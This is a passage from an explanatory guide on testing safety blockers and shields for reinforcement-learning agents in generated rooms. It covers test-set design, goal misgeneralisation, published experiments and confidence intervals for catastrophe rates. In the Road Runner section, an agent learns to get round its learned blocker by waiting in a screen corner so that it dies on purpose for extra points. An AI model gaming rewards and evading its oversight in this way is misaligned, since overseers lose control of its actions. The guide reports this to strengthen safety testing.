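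To detect this, the tester should save the rejected rooms and compare their gap widths, densities and route lengths with those of the accepted ones. If the filter rejects 2% of all rooms but 60% of those with narrow doorways, it is probably removing difficult rooms as well as impossible ones. Running a slower, more exact search on a few dozen rejected rooms will show whether they are actually impossible.

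It seems better to keep rooms with no route to the goal in a safety test, but to group them separately and leave them out of the task success rate. A robot in such a room can still stop and run out of time, which is an acceptable failure. These rooms may also be revealing, because a policy might act recklessly when there is no way through. The tester should remove rooms in which the robot starts in a state where it can't avoid a collision, such as at speed just in front of a pillar.

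### Rooms without danger

The opposite problem, layouts too easy to test safety, is harder to notice. All 13,800 layouts of the 5 by 5 grid with a single lava cell are solvable, but in 10,800 of them (78%) the lava lies on no shortest route from the agent to the goal. An agent that always takes a shortest route will cross those layouts safely even if it has learned nothing about lava. The lava blocks every shortest route and forces a detour in only 200 layouts (1.4%), so a random test of 1,000 layouts would contain about 14 of them.

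A low catastrophe rate on such a test could therefore be due to the layouts rather than the mechanism. The tester can check this by running the robot with the mechanism off. If the layouts are the cause, the robot will rarely crash in that run either. The tester can then place more hazards near likely routes, or report separately on the rooms where the robot came within a set distance of a hazard. That distance should be measured in the run with the mechanism off, because a mechanism that keeps the robot away from hazards would otherwise cause the rooms where it worked to be left out.

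### New seeds, old layouts

Different seeds can produce the same layout. If the generator draws 1,000 times from the 13,800 one-lava layouts, about 35 of the draws will repeat an earlier one. If it draws 10,000 times, nearly 2,900 will.

Repeats between training and testing are a more serious problem. If a team trains a blocker on 10,000 random layouts and tests it on 1,000 layouts from new seeds, on average about 516 of the test layouts will be exact copies of training layouts. A blocker that had memorised its training data would therefore pass about half the test.

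Many of the others will be mirror images or rotations. A square grid has eight symmetries, including the one that changes nothing, and counting rotations and mirror images as the same layout leaves only 1,755 different ones. After 10,000 training draws, over 99% of new test layouts will be copies, rotations or mirror images of something in the training set. Whether this is a problem depends on the system. A neural network that can handle a room won't automatically handle its mirror image, so the mirrored room is still a modest test. In a platform game, where the agent always runs to the right and gravity pulls down, a mirrored level is a new task.

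On a grid, the program can easily find duplicates by writing each layout as a string in all eight orientations, keeping the alphabetically first string and looking for it among those from the training set. In continuous rooms, exact copies hardly ever occur, but near copies do. The tester can measure how far each test room is from the most similar training room, for instance by the average displacement of the obstacles, and check whether the catastrophe rate rises with that distance. If it does, the mechanism depends on familiarity, and the average over all test rooms understates the catastrophe rate in the least familiar ones.

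### Three ways to separate training from testing

The simplest split uses new seeds for testing, with the same generator and settings. Kirk and colleagues write that holding out some seeds and training on all the others tests for little beyond memorisation. They still recommend it as the standard for all of reinforcement learning, because the older habit was to test agents in their training environment.

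In the second kind of split, the tester keeps part of a parameter's range out of training. If the training doorways are 0.8 to 1.1 or 1.3 to 1.6 metres wide, a 1.2-metre doorway tests *interpolation*, because its width is new but lies between widths used in training. A 0.65-metre doorway is narrower than any in training, so it tests *extrapolation*, which is usually much harder.

With two parameters, a test can also fall between interpolation and extrapolation. In an example by Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 then combines two values that the agent has seen only separately. For a robot, this might mean carrying a heavy load across a wet floor after training on each condition alone. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation whatever the gravity.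 Kirk and colleagues think standard methods are unlikely to succeed at extrapolation, since there is no reason to expect a policy to behave correctly at entirely unseen values.

The third split changes how often features occur, or where, though each feature may have appeared in training. For example, the test could use the same doorway widths as training but make the narrow ones common, or move the obstacles from the middle of the room to the walls.

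These splits support different claims. For example, if the mechanism passes the tests with narrower doorways, that is some evidence that it copes with narrow doorways, but no evidence about how it handles wet floors. Averaging several splits into a single "generalisation score" would hide such differences, so each split needs its own catastrophe rate.

### Moving danger from the centre to the edge

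Two recent studies use a shifted test that can be written in one line. Both concern *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which an agent adapts to a new task during the test by taking the record of its earlier episodes as input, without changing its network. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier tests of such agents for only placing the goal in positions not used in training. If the training goals are all on the black squares of a chessboard, a goal on a white square is still surrounded by familiar positions, so the agent may reach it by interpolation.

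The study therefore places obstacles and goals mostly near the centre of the map during training and mostly near the edge during testing. The agent always starts at the centre. For a grid cell *x* at distance d(x, c) from the centre *c*, the probabilities are

P_train(x) ∝ e^(−α·d(x, c)) and P_test(x) ∝ e^(α·d(x, c))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and α controls how strong the shift is. At α = 0 both distributions are uniform. The experiments use α = 0.5. One of the tasks is a 9 by 9 grid with 25 obstacles.

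The size of the shift can be calculated from the formula. The border contains 32 of the grid's 81 cells, and a single draw lands there about 18% of the time in training and about 62% in testing. The edge is therefore less familiar to the agent than the centre, but not unknown. The study proves that the overlap between the two distributions shrinks to zero as α grows without limit. They are still far from that point at α = 0.5, where the total variation distance for a single draw is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Whole rooms differ more than single draws do, because each contains 25 obstacles.

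The main text defines *d* as the straight-line distance, but the proof in the appendix squares it. This difference matters to anyone rebuilding the test. With the squared distance and α = 0.5, about 94% of single test draws would land in the four corner cells, making the test far more extreme.

In this study, the agent's return rose and its cost, the number of steps onto obstacles, fell over successive episodes on the edge-heavy maps. The agent had learned in training to keep this cost within a budget. A rival method that imitates recorded training histories also adapted in the grid task, but more slowly. In the continuous version, with simulated robots, that method's return improved but its cost did not fall.

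*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) added a safety mechanism to that agent and tested it on 100 tasks with the same shift. The mechanism estimates the future cost of each candidate action and makes an action less likely if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. In the grid task, the agent gets one unit of reward for reaching the goal. Its average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90, which means it reached the goal in about 90% of episodes, up from 62%. The average cost per episode fell from 1.66 to 0.87.

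The results for the two simulated robots are less clear. Both had higher costs with the mechanism than without it at first. The mechanism began to reduce costs in the third episode on a map for Point, the simpler robot, and in the second for the car. From those episodes on, it reduced the average cost from 4.0 to 2.99 for Point and from 2.95 to 2.37 for the car. But when Kwon and colleagues averaged over whole runs and a range of budgets, the reductions were only 2.1% and 1.0%. The figures for the first episodes matter most in a safety test, because being careful later doesn't undo earlier damage.

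Some of that early harm is unavoidable, because the agents in these tasks can't see the obstacles or the goal and have to discover them by contact. The tests therefore measure how quickly an agent learns from harm, not whether a blocker would recognise a visible hazard in an unusual place. The same placement formula could be used to test that. The tester should then also run the mechanism on new centre-heavy maps, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the harm is due to the shift.

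### What never changes is never tested

A generator can produce millions of levels that all share a property nobody thought about. In CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game and then moved the coin to a random place, as reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so adding more seeds from the same generator could not have distinguished the two goals.

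Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. When the cheese in a maze was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The ratio of chests to keys had stayed constant during training, which is easy to overlook when the number of each varies.

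Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. In the maze, however, when Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in progressively larger regions around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. How much variation is enough evidently depends on the task, so a tester has to find out by experiment.

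Later work shows how easy the failure is to miss. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result might look like partial success. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper's own training method reached 65.42%.

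In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved the agent's performance, but when it used its internal state to decide when to ask, it asked only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all.

None of these experiments included a blocker, but the same thing could plausibly happen to one. If every stairwell in the generated rooms is next to a wall, a blocker can learn to refuse steps near walls. It would score well on every held-out room but let the robot fall down a stairwell in the middle of the floor. Trinh and Nguyen's result also suggests that a warning system that reads the network's internal state might fail to give a warning, because that state may contain no information about a feature that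 was useless in training.

The tester can list what all generated rooms have in common: colours, the size of the robot, where hazards can appear, which hazards occur together, and the number of each. The tester should then either make each item a parameter or report it as a condition of the result. Some constants will remain, including the simulator's physics, which a later section discusses.

### The dispute over random generation

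Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that let the experimenter control levels only through a seed. The seed determines everything about a level at once, so the only meaningful choice left is how many levels to use for training. If an agent fails, the experimenter can't easily tell whether narrow gaps or fast enemies caused the failure. Finding out would require labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart. They conclude that such benchmarks test a "general" kind of generalisation and make specific problems hard to work on.

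Random generation is useful because people can only control what they have thought of. A hand-made series of tests might vary doorway width and then floor friction, but never combine a narrow doorway, a slippery floor and a cart approaching from behind. A random generator that includes all three elements will eventually produce that room. Kirk and colleagues accept that some random generation is necessary for enough variety, and they recommend environments that combine it with control. Two of their examples are Obstacle Tower, where the layouts are random but the experimenter can set the visual features, and MiniHack, where the experimenter describes as much of a level as needed and the generator fills in the rest.

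Both sides seem right, because random rooms help testers discover failures and controlled rooms help them find the causes. At a minimum, a generator should record the properties of every room it makes, so the tester can look for patterns among the failures. Recording these properties takes less work than making each one adjustable.

A mixed design divides the rooms into groups, called *strata*, by one or two properties that the tester controls, and leaves everything else in each group to chance. In the earlier example, the robot had nine collisions in 1,000 rooms. Suppose about 70 of those rooms had a doorway narrower than 0.7 metres, and six of the nine collisions happened in them. This suggests a problem with narrow doorways, but 70 rooms are too few to measure it well. In a new test, the tester generates 500 rooms with narrow doorways and 500 with wider ones, and finds 40 collisions in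 the first group (8%) and 2 in the second (0.4%).

Simply pooling these results would give 42 collisions in 1,000 rooms, or 4.2%. That figure is misleading, because the tester chose to make narrow doorways common. To estimate the rate for the original generator, each group's rate has to be weighted by the group's natural share:

0.07 × 8% + 0.93 × 0.4% ≈ 0.9%

This matches the original nine in 1,000, but the reader also learns where the danger is. In a building full of narrow doorways, the expected rate would be closer to 8%.

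The number of strata has to stay small. Six parameters with three levels each make 729 combinations, so a test of 1,000 rooms has only one or two per combination on average. Controlling the two or three properties most likely to cause a catastrophe is usually enough.

### Using an existing benchmark

Many testers will start from an existing benchmark. "Random" can mean quite different things in a benchmark's description, as a comparison of five well-known benchmarks shows.

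| Benchmark | Setting | What varies | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Simulated robots that reach goals, press buttons or push boxes | Positions of the robot, goal and hazards | Each standard task has fixed numbers and types of hazards |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Successor to Safety Gym, with additional tasks such as running under a speed limit | Depends on the task | Some tasks keep walls and obstacles in place |
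| SafeLife | Grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules by which patterns of cells grow and die | Layout and patterns of cells | Damage means disturbing patterns unrelated to the task, not injury to the agent |
| MetaDrive (formerly PGDrive) | Simulated driving | Road maps and traffic | New maps alone do not test changes in how the car handles |
| HASARD | First-person tasks built on the video game Doom | Object positions and three levels of difficulty | A harder level can change several things at once |

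Of the five, MetaDrive comes closest to the mixed design. Kirk and colleagues classify it as combining seed-based generation with settings the experimenter can control, and they list its starting states and dynamics as variable.

Safety-Gymnasium shows why the tester should look at each task individually. In the car experiments described in the previous section, the walls and pillars didn't move, so a thousand seeds would have varied the starting position but not the room. For its speed-limit tasks, *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* had to add variation by drawing target speeds from multipliers between 0.5 and 1.0. It describes the ones held out for testing as easier than the maps with hazards at the edge.

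### Freezing the test set

Once the rooms pass these checks, the tester fixes the list of test seeds. Until then, all development should use a separate set of rooms. If a team adjusts the blocker's threshold after each look at the test results, it gradually fits the mechanism to those rooms, even if no network trains on them. A second set of test rooms, generated in advance and used only once, can reveal this. A mechanism that does clearly worse on the second set than on the first has probably been tuned to the first.

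Saving only the seeds is risky, because a seed reproduces the same room only with the same version of the generator. If a programmer adds a parameter for floor colour and the program draws its value before placing the obstacles, every later random number shifts by one place and the old seeds produce different rooms. Giving each parameter its own stream of random numbers prevents this. It is safer still to save the finished rooms as files with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. Before each test, the program rebuilds the rooms and compares the checksums.

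The seed for the room should also be separate from the seed for chance events during the episode, such as a skid on a wet floor. Kirk and colleagues likewise treat the level as something the experimenter selects and the events within it as chance that nobody controls in the real world. With two seeds, the tester can repeat a room many times with different events and tell whether it is always dangerous or the robot was just unlucky.

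## What experiments have found about blocking in unseen environments

The 2019 study by Kenton and colleagues is still a useful model for this kind of test. It used held-out environments, counted catastrophes separately from acceptable failures, and compared agents with and without a blocker. Later studies tested other mechanisms in harder settings, but most left out at least one of these.

### Lava in a 5 by 5 grid

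Each environment was a 5 by 5 grid with an agent, one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava, and either event ended the episode. If neither happened within 50 steps, the episode ended with a reward of zero. In the Full setting, the agent observed the whole map. In the Reveal setting, it began with part of the map and uncovered the rest through a 3 by 3 window as it moved, so it sometimes had to search for the goal.

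Kenton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. They varied the number of training grids, up to 1,000, and used nine training runs for each method. They then tested the agents on held-out grids from the same generator, where the agents always took the action with the highest estimate.

The blocker was trained after the DQN had finished learning. It checked the DQN's actions in order of the DQN's preference. An episode in which it blocked every action counted as unsolved but not as a catastrophe. With one lava cell, at most one action from any position leads into lava, so whenever the blocker blocked every action, at most one block was correct and the rest were false.

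The plain DQN still ran into lava in unseen grids after training on 1,000 grids, although about 40% of those test grids would have been copies, mirror images or rotations of a training grid.

The blocker and an ensemble of nine separately trained DQNs, which chose actions by their average estimate, both reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. In one example, a single member of the ensemble would have stepped into the lava, but the average estimate of the nine favored a different action, and the blocker also prevented the step. No method was perfect on the unseen grids. Kenton and colleagues published the rates as curves, without exact figures.

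With more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker solved fewer unseen grids than the plain agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect the blocker was overcautious. This would explain why the blocker reduced performance only with larger training sets. An agent trained on ten grids often fails anyway, so a false block rarely prevents a success. As the agent improves, false blocks prevent more successes.

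Agents solved more unseen grids in Full than in Reveal, but catastrophes were about equally common in both. This is probably because the 3 by 3 window always shows any lava next to the agent, while the goal can be out of view.

In these grids, if the agent moves in four directions, only 80 combinations of agent and lava positions put the lava one step away. A blocker only needs to learn to recognise those 80 situations. It would have to learn far more in a room with stairs and moving carts.

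### Jumps that end in lava

In the second part of the study, Kenton and colleagues used a simplified version of CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. They trained five agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels) with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They then combined the five agents by majority vote or by averaging their outputs. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes compared with single agents, although there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

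Kenton and colleagues did not try the blocker in CoinRun, which is easy to miss because they write in the abstract that "similar methods" did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. Their results are therefore not evidence that a blocker fails in CoinRun, although one trained on single-step labels would probably miss jumps that end in lava several steps later. The researchers suspect that this delay made catastrophes harder to reduce in CoinRun than in the grids.

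The rewards may have contributed too. In the grids, the agent lost a point for entering lava and nothing for running out of time. In CoinRun, a catastrophe and a timeout both ended the episode with a reward of −5, so training gave the agent little reason to prefer the timeout, which was the acceptable failure.

Instead of blocking actions, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the agents could warn a human supervisor. Each agent had a *value function*, which estimates the reward still to come. For every state, they combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five estimates into a warning score:

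U = αμ + βσ

The standard deviation measures how much the agents disagree, and disagreement can be a sign of an unfamiliar state. The constants α and β set the weight of each part of the score U. The supervisor would receive a warning when U crossed a threshold. A good score flags most catastrophes with few false alarms.

On 1,000 test levels, predictions were much better one step ahead than ten steps ahead. Adding the disagreement clearly improved one-step predictions for agents trained on 10 levels, but it helped less with longer prediction windows or more training levels. The error bands came from resampling one pass through the 1,000 levels, so they don't show how much the results would vary with newly trained agents.

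Warnings one step before a catastrophe were more accurate than warnings ten steps before, but they would often come too late. By then the agent is usually in mid-air, and a supervisor who can only choose its next action can't save it. A ten-step warning might arrive before the jump.

### An agent that found a gap in the blocker

Kenton and colleagues built on the blocker in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). In that experiment, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking while the agent continued to learn.

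This worked in two games with simple catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own barriers. The agent avoided both catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as the catastrophe, the final blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

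With an earlier version of the Road Runner blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate without oversight. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earned the agent more points than moving on. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote that chases it. The blocker presumably missed this because that position looked unlike the others. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

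In this case, the agent's behaviour had changed but the game had not. A test like that of Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy no longer learns, would not reveal such a failure. The early blocker would have appeared successful in a test that ended after 15 million frames. If the agent will keep learning in use, the tester should let it train with the blocker in place for at least as long and record the catastrophe rate throughout.

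Saunders and colleagues also tried the Pong blocker with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter it. Adding a similar check to a test in random rooms takes little extra work, because the tester only has to train one more policy to seek out danger.

Learning from a person is slow when danger is rare. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds to label each observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A simulator that labels catastrophes automatically saves this human time.

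### A shield that learns its own model

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) tested *latent shielding*. The agent learns a compact model of the environment from images, and the shield uses that model to simulate what might follow a proposed action. If too many simulated futures contain a violation, the shield tries other actions.

He and colleagues tested a shield in a grid task where the agent spends 500 steps collecting targets while avoiding red cells. The shield simulated 20 futures, each two steps long. They used a fixed grid and procedurally generated grids, and averaged results over five training runs. The figures below are for the generated grids.

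| Agent | Reward per test episode | Violations per test episode | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shield | 8,084 | 4.50 | 14,018 |
| No shield | 6,825 | 33.7 | 15,309 |
| Shield that looks ahead in the real simulator | 1,938 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), without a shield | −1,588 | 19.60 | 18,705 |

In the generated grids, agents with the latent shield committed about 7.5 times fewer violations at test time than agents without a shield. The ratio was the same on the fixed grid (0.30 against 2.25 violations per episode). During training, however, the latent shield prevented few violations in the generated grids, because it needs examples of danger to learn its model.

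Two features of the design make the sevenfold reduction hard to interpret. He and colleagues describe no separate set of test grids, so it isn't clear how unfamiliar the test layouts were. The shielded agent also trained with its shield on and received a penalty whenever the shield intervened, while the comparison agent had neither. The reduction therefore combines the effect of the shield with the effect of different training. Testing the shielded agent with its shield off would have separated the two effects.

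The agent whose shield used the real simulator had no violations, but it earned less than a quarter of the latent-shield agent's reward. He et al. suggest that an agent that never enters unsafe cells has difficulty representing them in its own model, which may partly explain the lower reward.

### Unseen patients

In medicine, the unseen environment can be another patient. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, ICML 2026) tested agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. The patients differ in traits that the agent can't observe, such as how strongly they respond to insulin.

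The study covered eight algorithms that limit danger during training, three age groups, and three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one), for a total of 72 settings. In each age group and condition, the agent trained on one patient and then treated nine others. Training scenarios lasted one simulated day and the test lasted seven, so both the patient and the duration changed.

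The main measure was *time in range*, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Without a shield, seven of the eight algorithms achieved 83% to 89% on the training patients and 74% to 78% on the unseen ones. All seven met the study's safety requirements (time in range above 80% and a clinical risk index below 5) on the training patients but missed them on the unseen ones. The eighth algorithm stayed below 40% on both groups.

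Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield without retraining the policies. It takes the insulin doses the policy considers most probable, pairs each with every possible meal, and uses a neural network to predict the patient's glucose. If the prediction comes too close to either end of the range, the shield makes that action less likely but does not forbid it:

shielded probability of *a* ∝ π(a | s) · e^M(s, a)

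Here π(a | s) is the policy's own probability for action *a*, and M is a finite number that is negative for risky actions. If M is −3 (an invented value) and there is only one alternative action, the shield lowers a risky action's probability from 60% to about 7%, but from 99% to only about 83%. A shield of this kind therefore helps least when the policy gives a risky action a very high probability. This fits the result for the worst algorithm, which gained at most three percentage points of time in range.

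What the shield does also depends on the current glucose level:

- **80 mg/dL and above:** it checks the predictions and penalises risky actions.
- **From 60 up to 80:** it switches the predictions off and leaves the decision to the policy.
- **Below 60:** it forces the patient to take carbohydrates and blocks all insulin, whatever the predictions.

Kwon and colleagues switched the predictions off in the middle band because small errors near the boundary made the shield correct the patient repeatedly and unnecessarily. The band includes the clinical limit for low glucose, 70 mg/dL. Below that limit, a rule in the simulator rejects extra insulin for every agent, but between 70 and 80 neither the rule nor the predictions apply. They also prove a safety guarantee, which depends on accurate predictions and covers only the actions that the shield permits. It doesn't cover penalised actions that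 the policy takes anyway, or decisions in the band where the predictions are switched off.

The abstract reports that time in range rose by 13% to 14% for strong baselines such as PPO-Lag and CPO, two widely used algorithms for learning under a safety limit. Those gains occurred only in type 2 diabetes with a pump. The table gives the change in percentage points for each condition.

| Condition | PPO-Lag | CPO | Average of all eight algorithms |
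|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +8.05 | +4.70 | +4.5 |
| Type 2 with pump | +14.15 | +13.54 | +7.8 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.46 | +5.17 | +4.4 |

In type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range improved with the shield, but glucose varied more than without it for three algorithms, including PPO-Lag. The study's best time in range, 95% with CPO in type 2 with a pump, still leaves a patient out of range for about eight hours a week. Time in range doesn't distinguish hours when glucose is slightly too high from hours when it is dangerously low, so it can't replace a catastrophe rate.

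Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, which often produced worse results than no shield because its fallback actions were themselves dangerous. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended meals, which pushed glucose up again.

### Unfamiliar physics and more obstacles

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied how two simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium responded to actions in four tasks. In training, they drew values for five properties, including gravity, mass and friction, from the range 0.3 to 1.7. In the shifted test, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles.

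The shield estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements and predicts the next state for several candidate actions. It adds a safety margin that grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate. If no candidate passes the safety check, the robot takes the one with the best safety score.

In the shifted tests, the shield performed well on its own and best when combined with a training method that steers the policy away from costly regions. Kwon and colleagues plot reward against the rate of violations, averaged over three training runs. The physics and the number of obstacles changed together, so the results don't show how well the shield handles either change alone. Most of the rival algorithms received the true physical values as inputs, which was meant to give them an advantage. That advantage may have been small, because the values in the shifted tests lay outside the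 range used to train their networks.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) changed only how crowded the environment was between training and testing. Groups of three agents trained with three obstacles in two dimensions or six in three dimensions, then faced more agents or obstacles on a map of the same size. The paper reports that its control layer kept the agents safe, while the rival methods failed to as the number of agents grew.

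Results from policies without a blocker also suggest that obstacles make new tasks much harder. In the certificate tests by Subramanian and colleagues, some methods designed to generalise had few violations in tasks without obstacles. In tasks with obstacles, some runs of such methods with a simulated car or robot arm broke the certificate's conditions in over 90% of states, partly because of how the certificate scores collisions.

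### What blocking costs the task

These studies differ in how well they can reveal a loss of task success. Kenton and colleagues counted solved grids and catastrophes separately, so they could see that the blocker left more grids unsolved. Time in range can't show a conflict between safety and task success, because keeping glucose in range is both the agent's task and its safety requirement.

The reward in the latent-shielding grids also mixes safety and task success. The shielded agent earned 1,259 more points per episode than the unshielded one, but about 1,170 of those came from committing 29.2 fewer violations, since entering a red cell carries a 40-point penalty. The two agents probably did about equally well at finding targets.

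In that study's other environment, a simulated car has to stop as close as possible to a cliff edge, and its controls sometimes stick. When they stuck with a probability of 10% at each step, neither the unshielded agent nor the one with the latent shield drove off the cliff during testing. The shield therefore had no violations to prevent, and the average reward was lower with it (8.57 against 10.76). When the probability was 50%, violations fell from 0.54 to 0.18 per episode with the shield, and the average reward rose from 6.63 to 8.10. The rewards varied a lot, so these differences are only suggestive.

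A policy can also get a low catastrophe rate by hardly moving. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested driving agents that had no blocker and learned with the help of a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. In a racing task on held-out maps, these agents had catastrophes in 8% of episodes, compared with 2% for PPO-Lag. But PPO-Lag made almost no progress on the new maps, with an average reward of about 0.10 compared with about 40 in training, so its lower catastrophe rate is weak evidence that it drives safely.

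### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

The studies agree that training an agent to be safe in some environments doesn't reliably make it safe in others. The mechanisms they tested usually reduced harm, but eliminated it only in Atari games with simple catastrophes and when a shield had access to the real simulator. In the cliff task with few control failures, the car was safe with or without a shield.

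Their numbers, however, measure different things.

| Study | What was new in the test | Measure of harm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, grids | Layout | Share of episodes that end in lava | Agent without the blocker |
| Saunders and colleagues, Road Runner | The agent's behaviour | Deaths per frame | Agent trained without oversight |
| He and colleagues, generated grids | Layout, to an unknown degree | Violations per 500-step episode | Agent trained without the shield |
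| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes | Patient and length of the test | Time in range and risk index | Same policy without the shield |
| Kwon and colleagues, robots | Physics and number of obstacles | Share of steps with a violation | Policies from several other algorithms |

How much a shield appears to help can depend on the unit used to report violations. After the sevenfold reduction in the latent-shielding grids, 4.5 violations per episode remained. If these were spread randomly over the episodes, about 99% of episodes would still contain at least one. The shield would then show almost no improvement on the measure that Kenton and colleagues used, the share of episodes with at least one violation. Similarly, the seemingly small rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame in Road Runner amounts to about a 10% chance of a death over 1,000 frames.

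The choice of comparison matters just as much. The diabetes study used the same policy with and without the shield, so the difference in results is due to the shield. In the latent-shielding study, the difference also includes the effect of training.

Pooling results can mislead even within one study. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a training method with the same name as the one in *Seeing Before Colliding* at three difficulty levels of the driving simulator MetaDrive. The method's catastrophe rate was 18.7 percentage points higher than PPO-Lag's on the easy level, 2.0 points higher on the medium level and 12.2 points lower on the hard level. The simple average is an increase of about 3 points, which doesn't describe any of the three levels. Traffic density and map size both changed between levels, so the results don't show which of them reversed the effect. The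 easy level also had only three training runs and the medium level five, too few to be confident of even the direction of the effect at either level.

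## How many environments are enough

Suppose the robot crosses 20 held-out rooms with its safety mechanism on and never collides. A robot that collides in one room out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of crossing 20 rooms without a collision, so this result doesn't rule out a collision rate that high. The same result over more rooms would rule out lower rates.

### A test without a single catastrophe

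If the true catastrophe rate is *p* and each room is an independent draw from the generator, the probability of no catastrophe in *n* rooms is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this upper bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 1,000 rooms without a failure, it is 0.3%.

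The 95% confidence means that if many testers calculate the bound this way, it will be at or above the true collision rate in at least 95% of their tests. It doesn't follow that there is a 95% chance that this particular robot collides in fewer than 0.3% of rooms.

Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rooms without a failure. With episodes of 500 steps at 2,000 steps per second, that is about two hours of simulation on one processor core, plus the time to run the policy and the mechanism. A rate below one in a million takes three million rooms, or nearly nine days. (The next section covers weighted sampling, which can estimate very small rates with fewer episodes.)

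In a very small environment, the tester may not need a bound. The 5 by 5 grid with one lava cell has only 13,800 layouts. If the grid, the policy and the mechanism are all deterministic, running every layout once gives the exact catastrophe rate.

### When some rooms end in a collision

The robot from the earlier example had nine collisions in 1,000 rooms with the mechanism on. The *exact binomial interval*, or Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates compatible with this result. Its lower end is the rate at which nine or more collisions would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer would happen that rarely. Here the interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%. For the 120 collisions with the mechanism off, it runs from about 10% to 14%.

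Many reports use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For nine collisions, it gives 0.3% to 1.5%, which is too low at both ends and makes the robot look safer than the data justify. For zero collisions, the interval has zero width. Gao and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson or Wilson interval for rates near zero or one.

The exact interval splits the 5% error probability evenly between its two sides, while the 3/n bound puts all of it on one side. After 1,000 clean rooms, the upper limit is therefore 0.37% with the exact interval and 0.30% with the 3/n bound. Researchers can report either if they state which one they used.

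Intervals also show how imprecise a test's estimates are for small groups of rooms. In the example, six of the nine collisions happened in about 70 rooms with narrow doorways, so the interval for their collision rate runs from about 3% to 18%. In the follow-up test, which had 40 collisions in 500 such rooms, the interval narrows to about 6% to 11%.

### Comparing mechanism on and off in the same rooms

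Because the robot crossed the same 1,000 rooms with and without the mechanism, the tester can sort them by both outcomes.

| | No collision with mechanism on | Collision with mechanism on |
|---|---|---|
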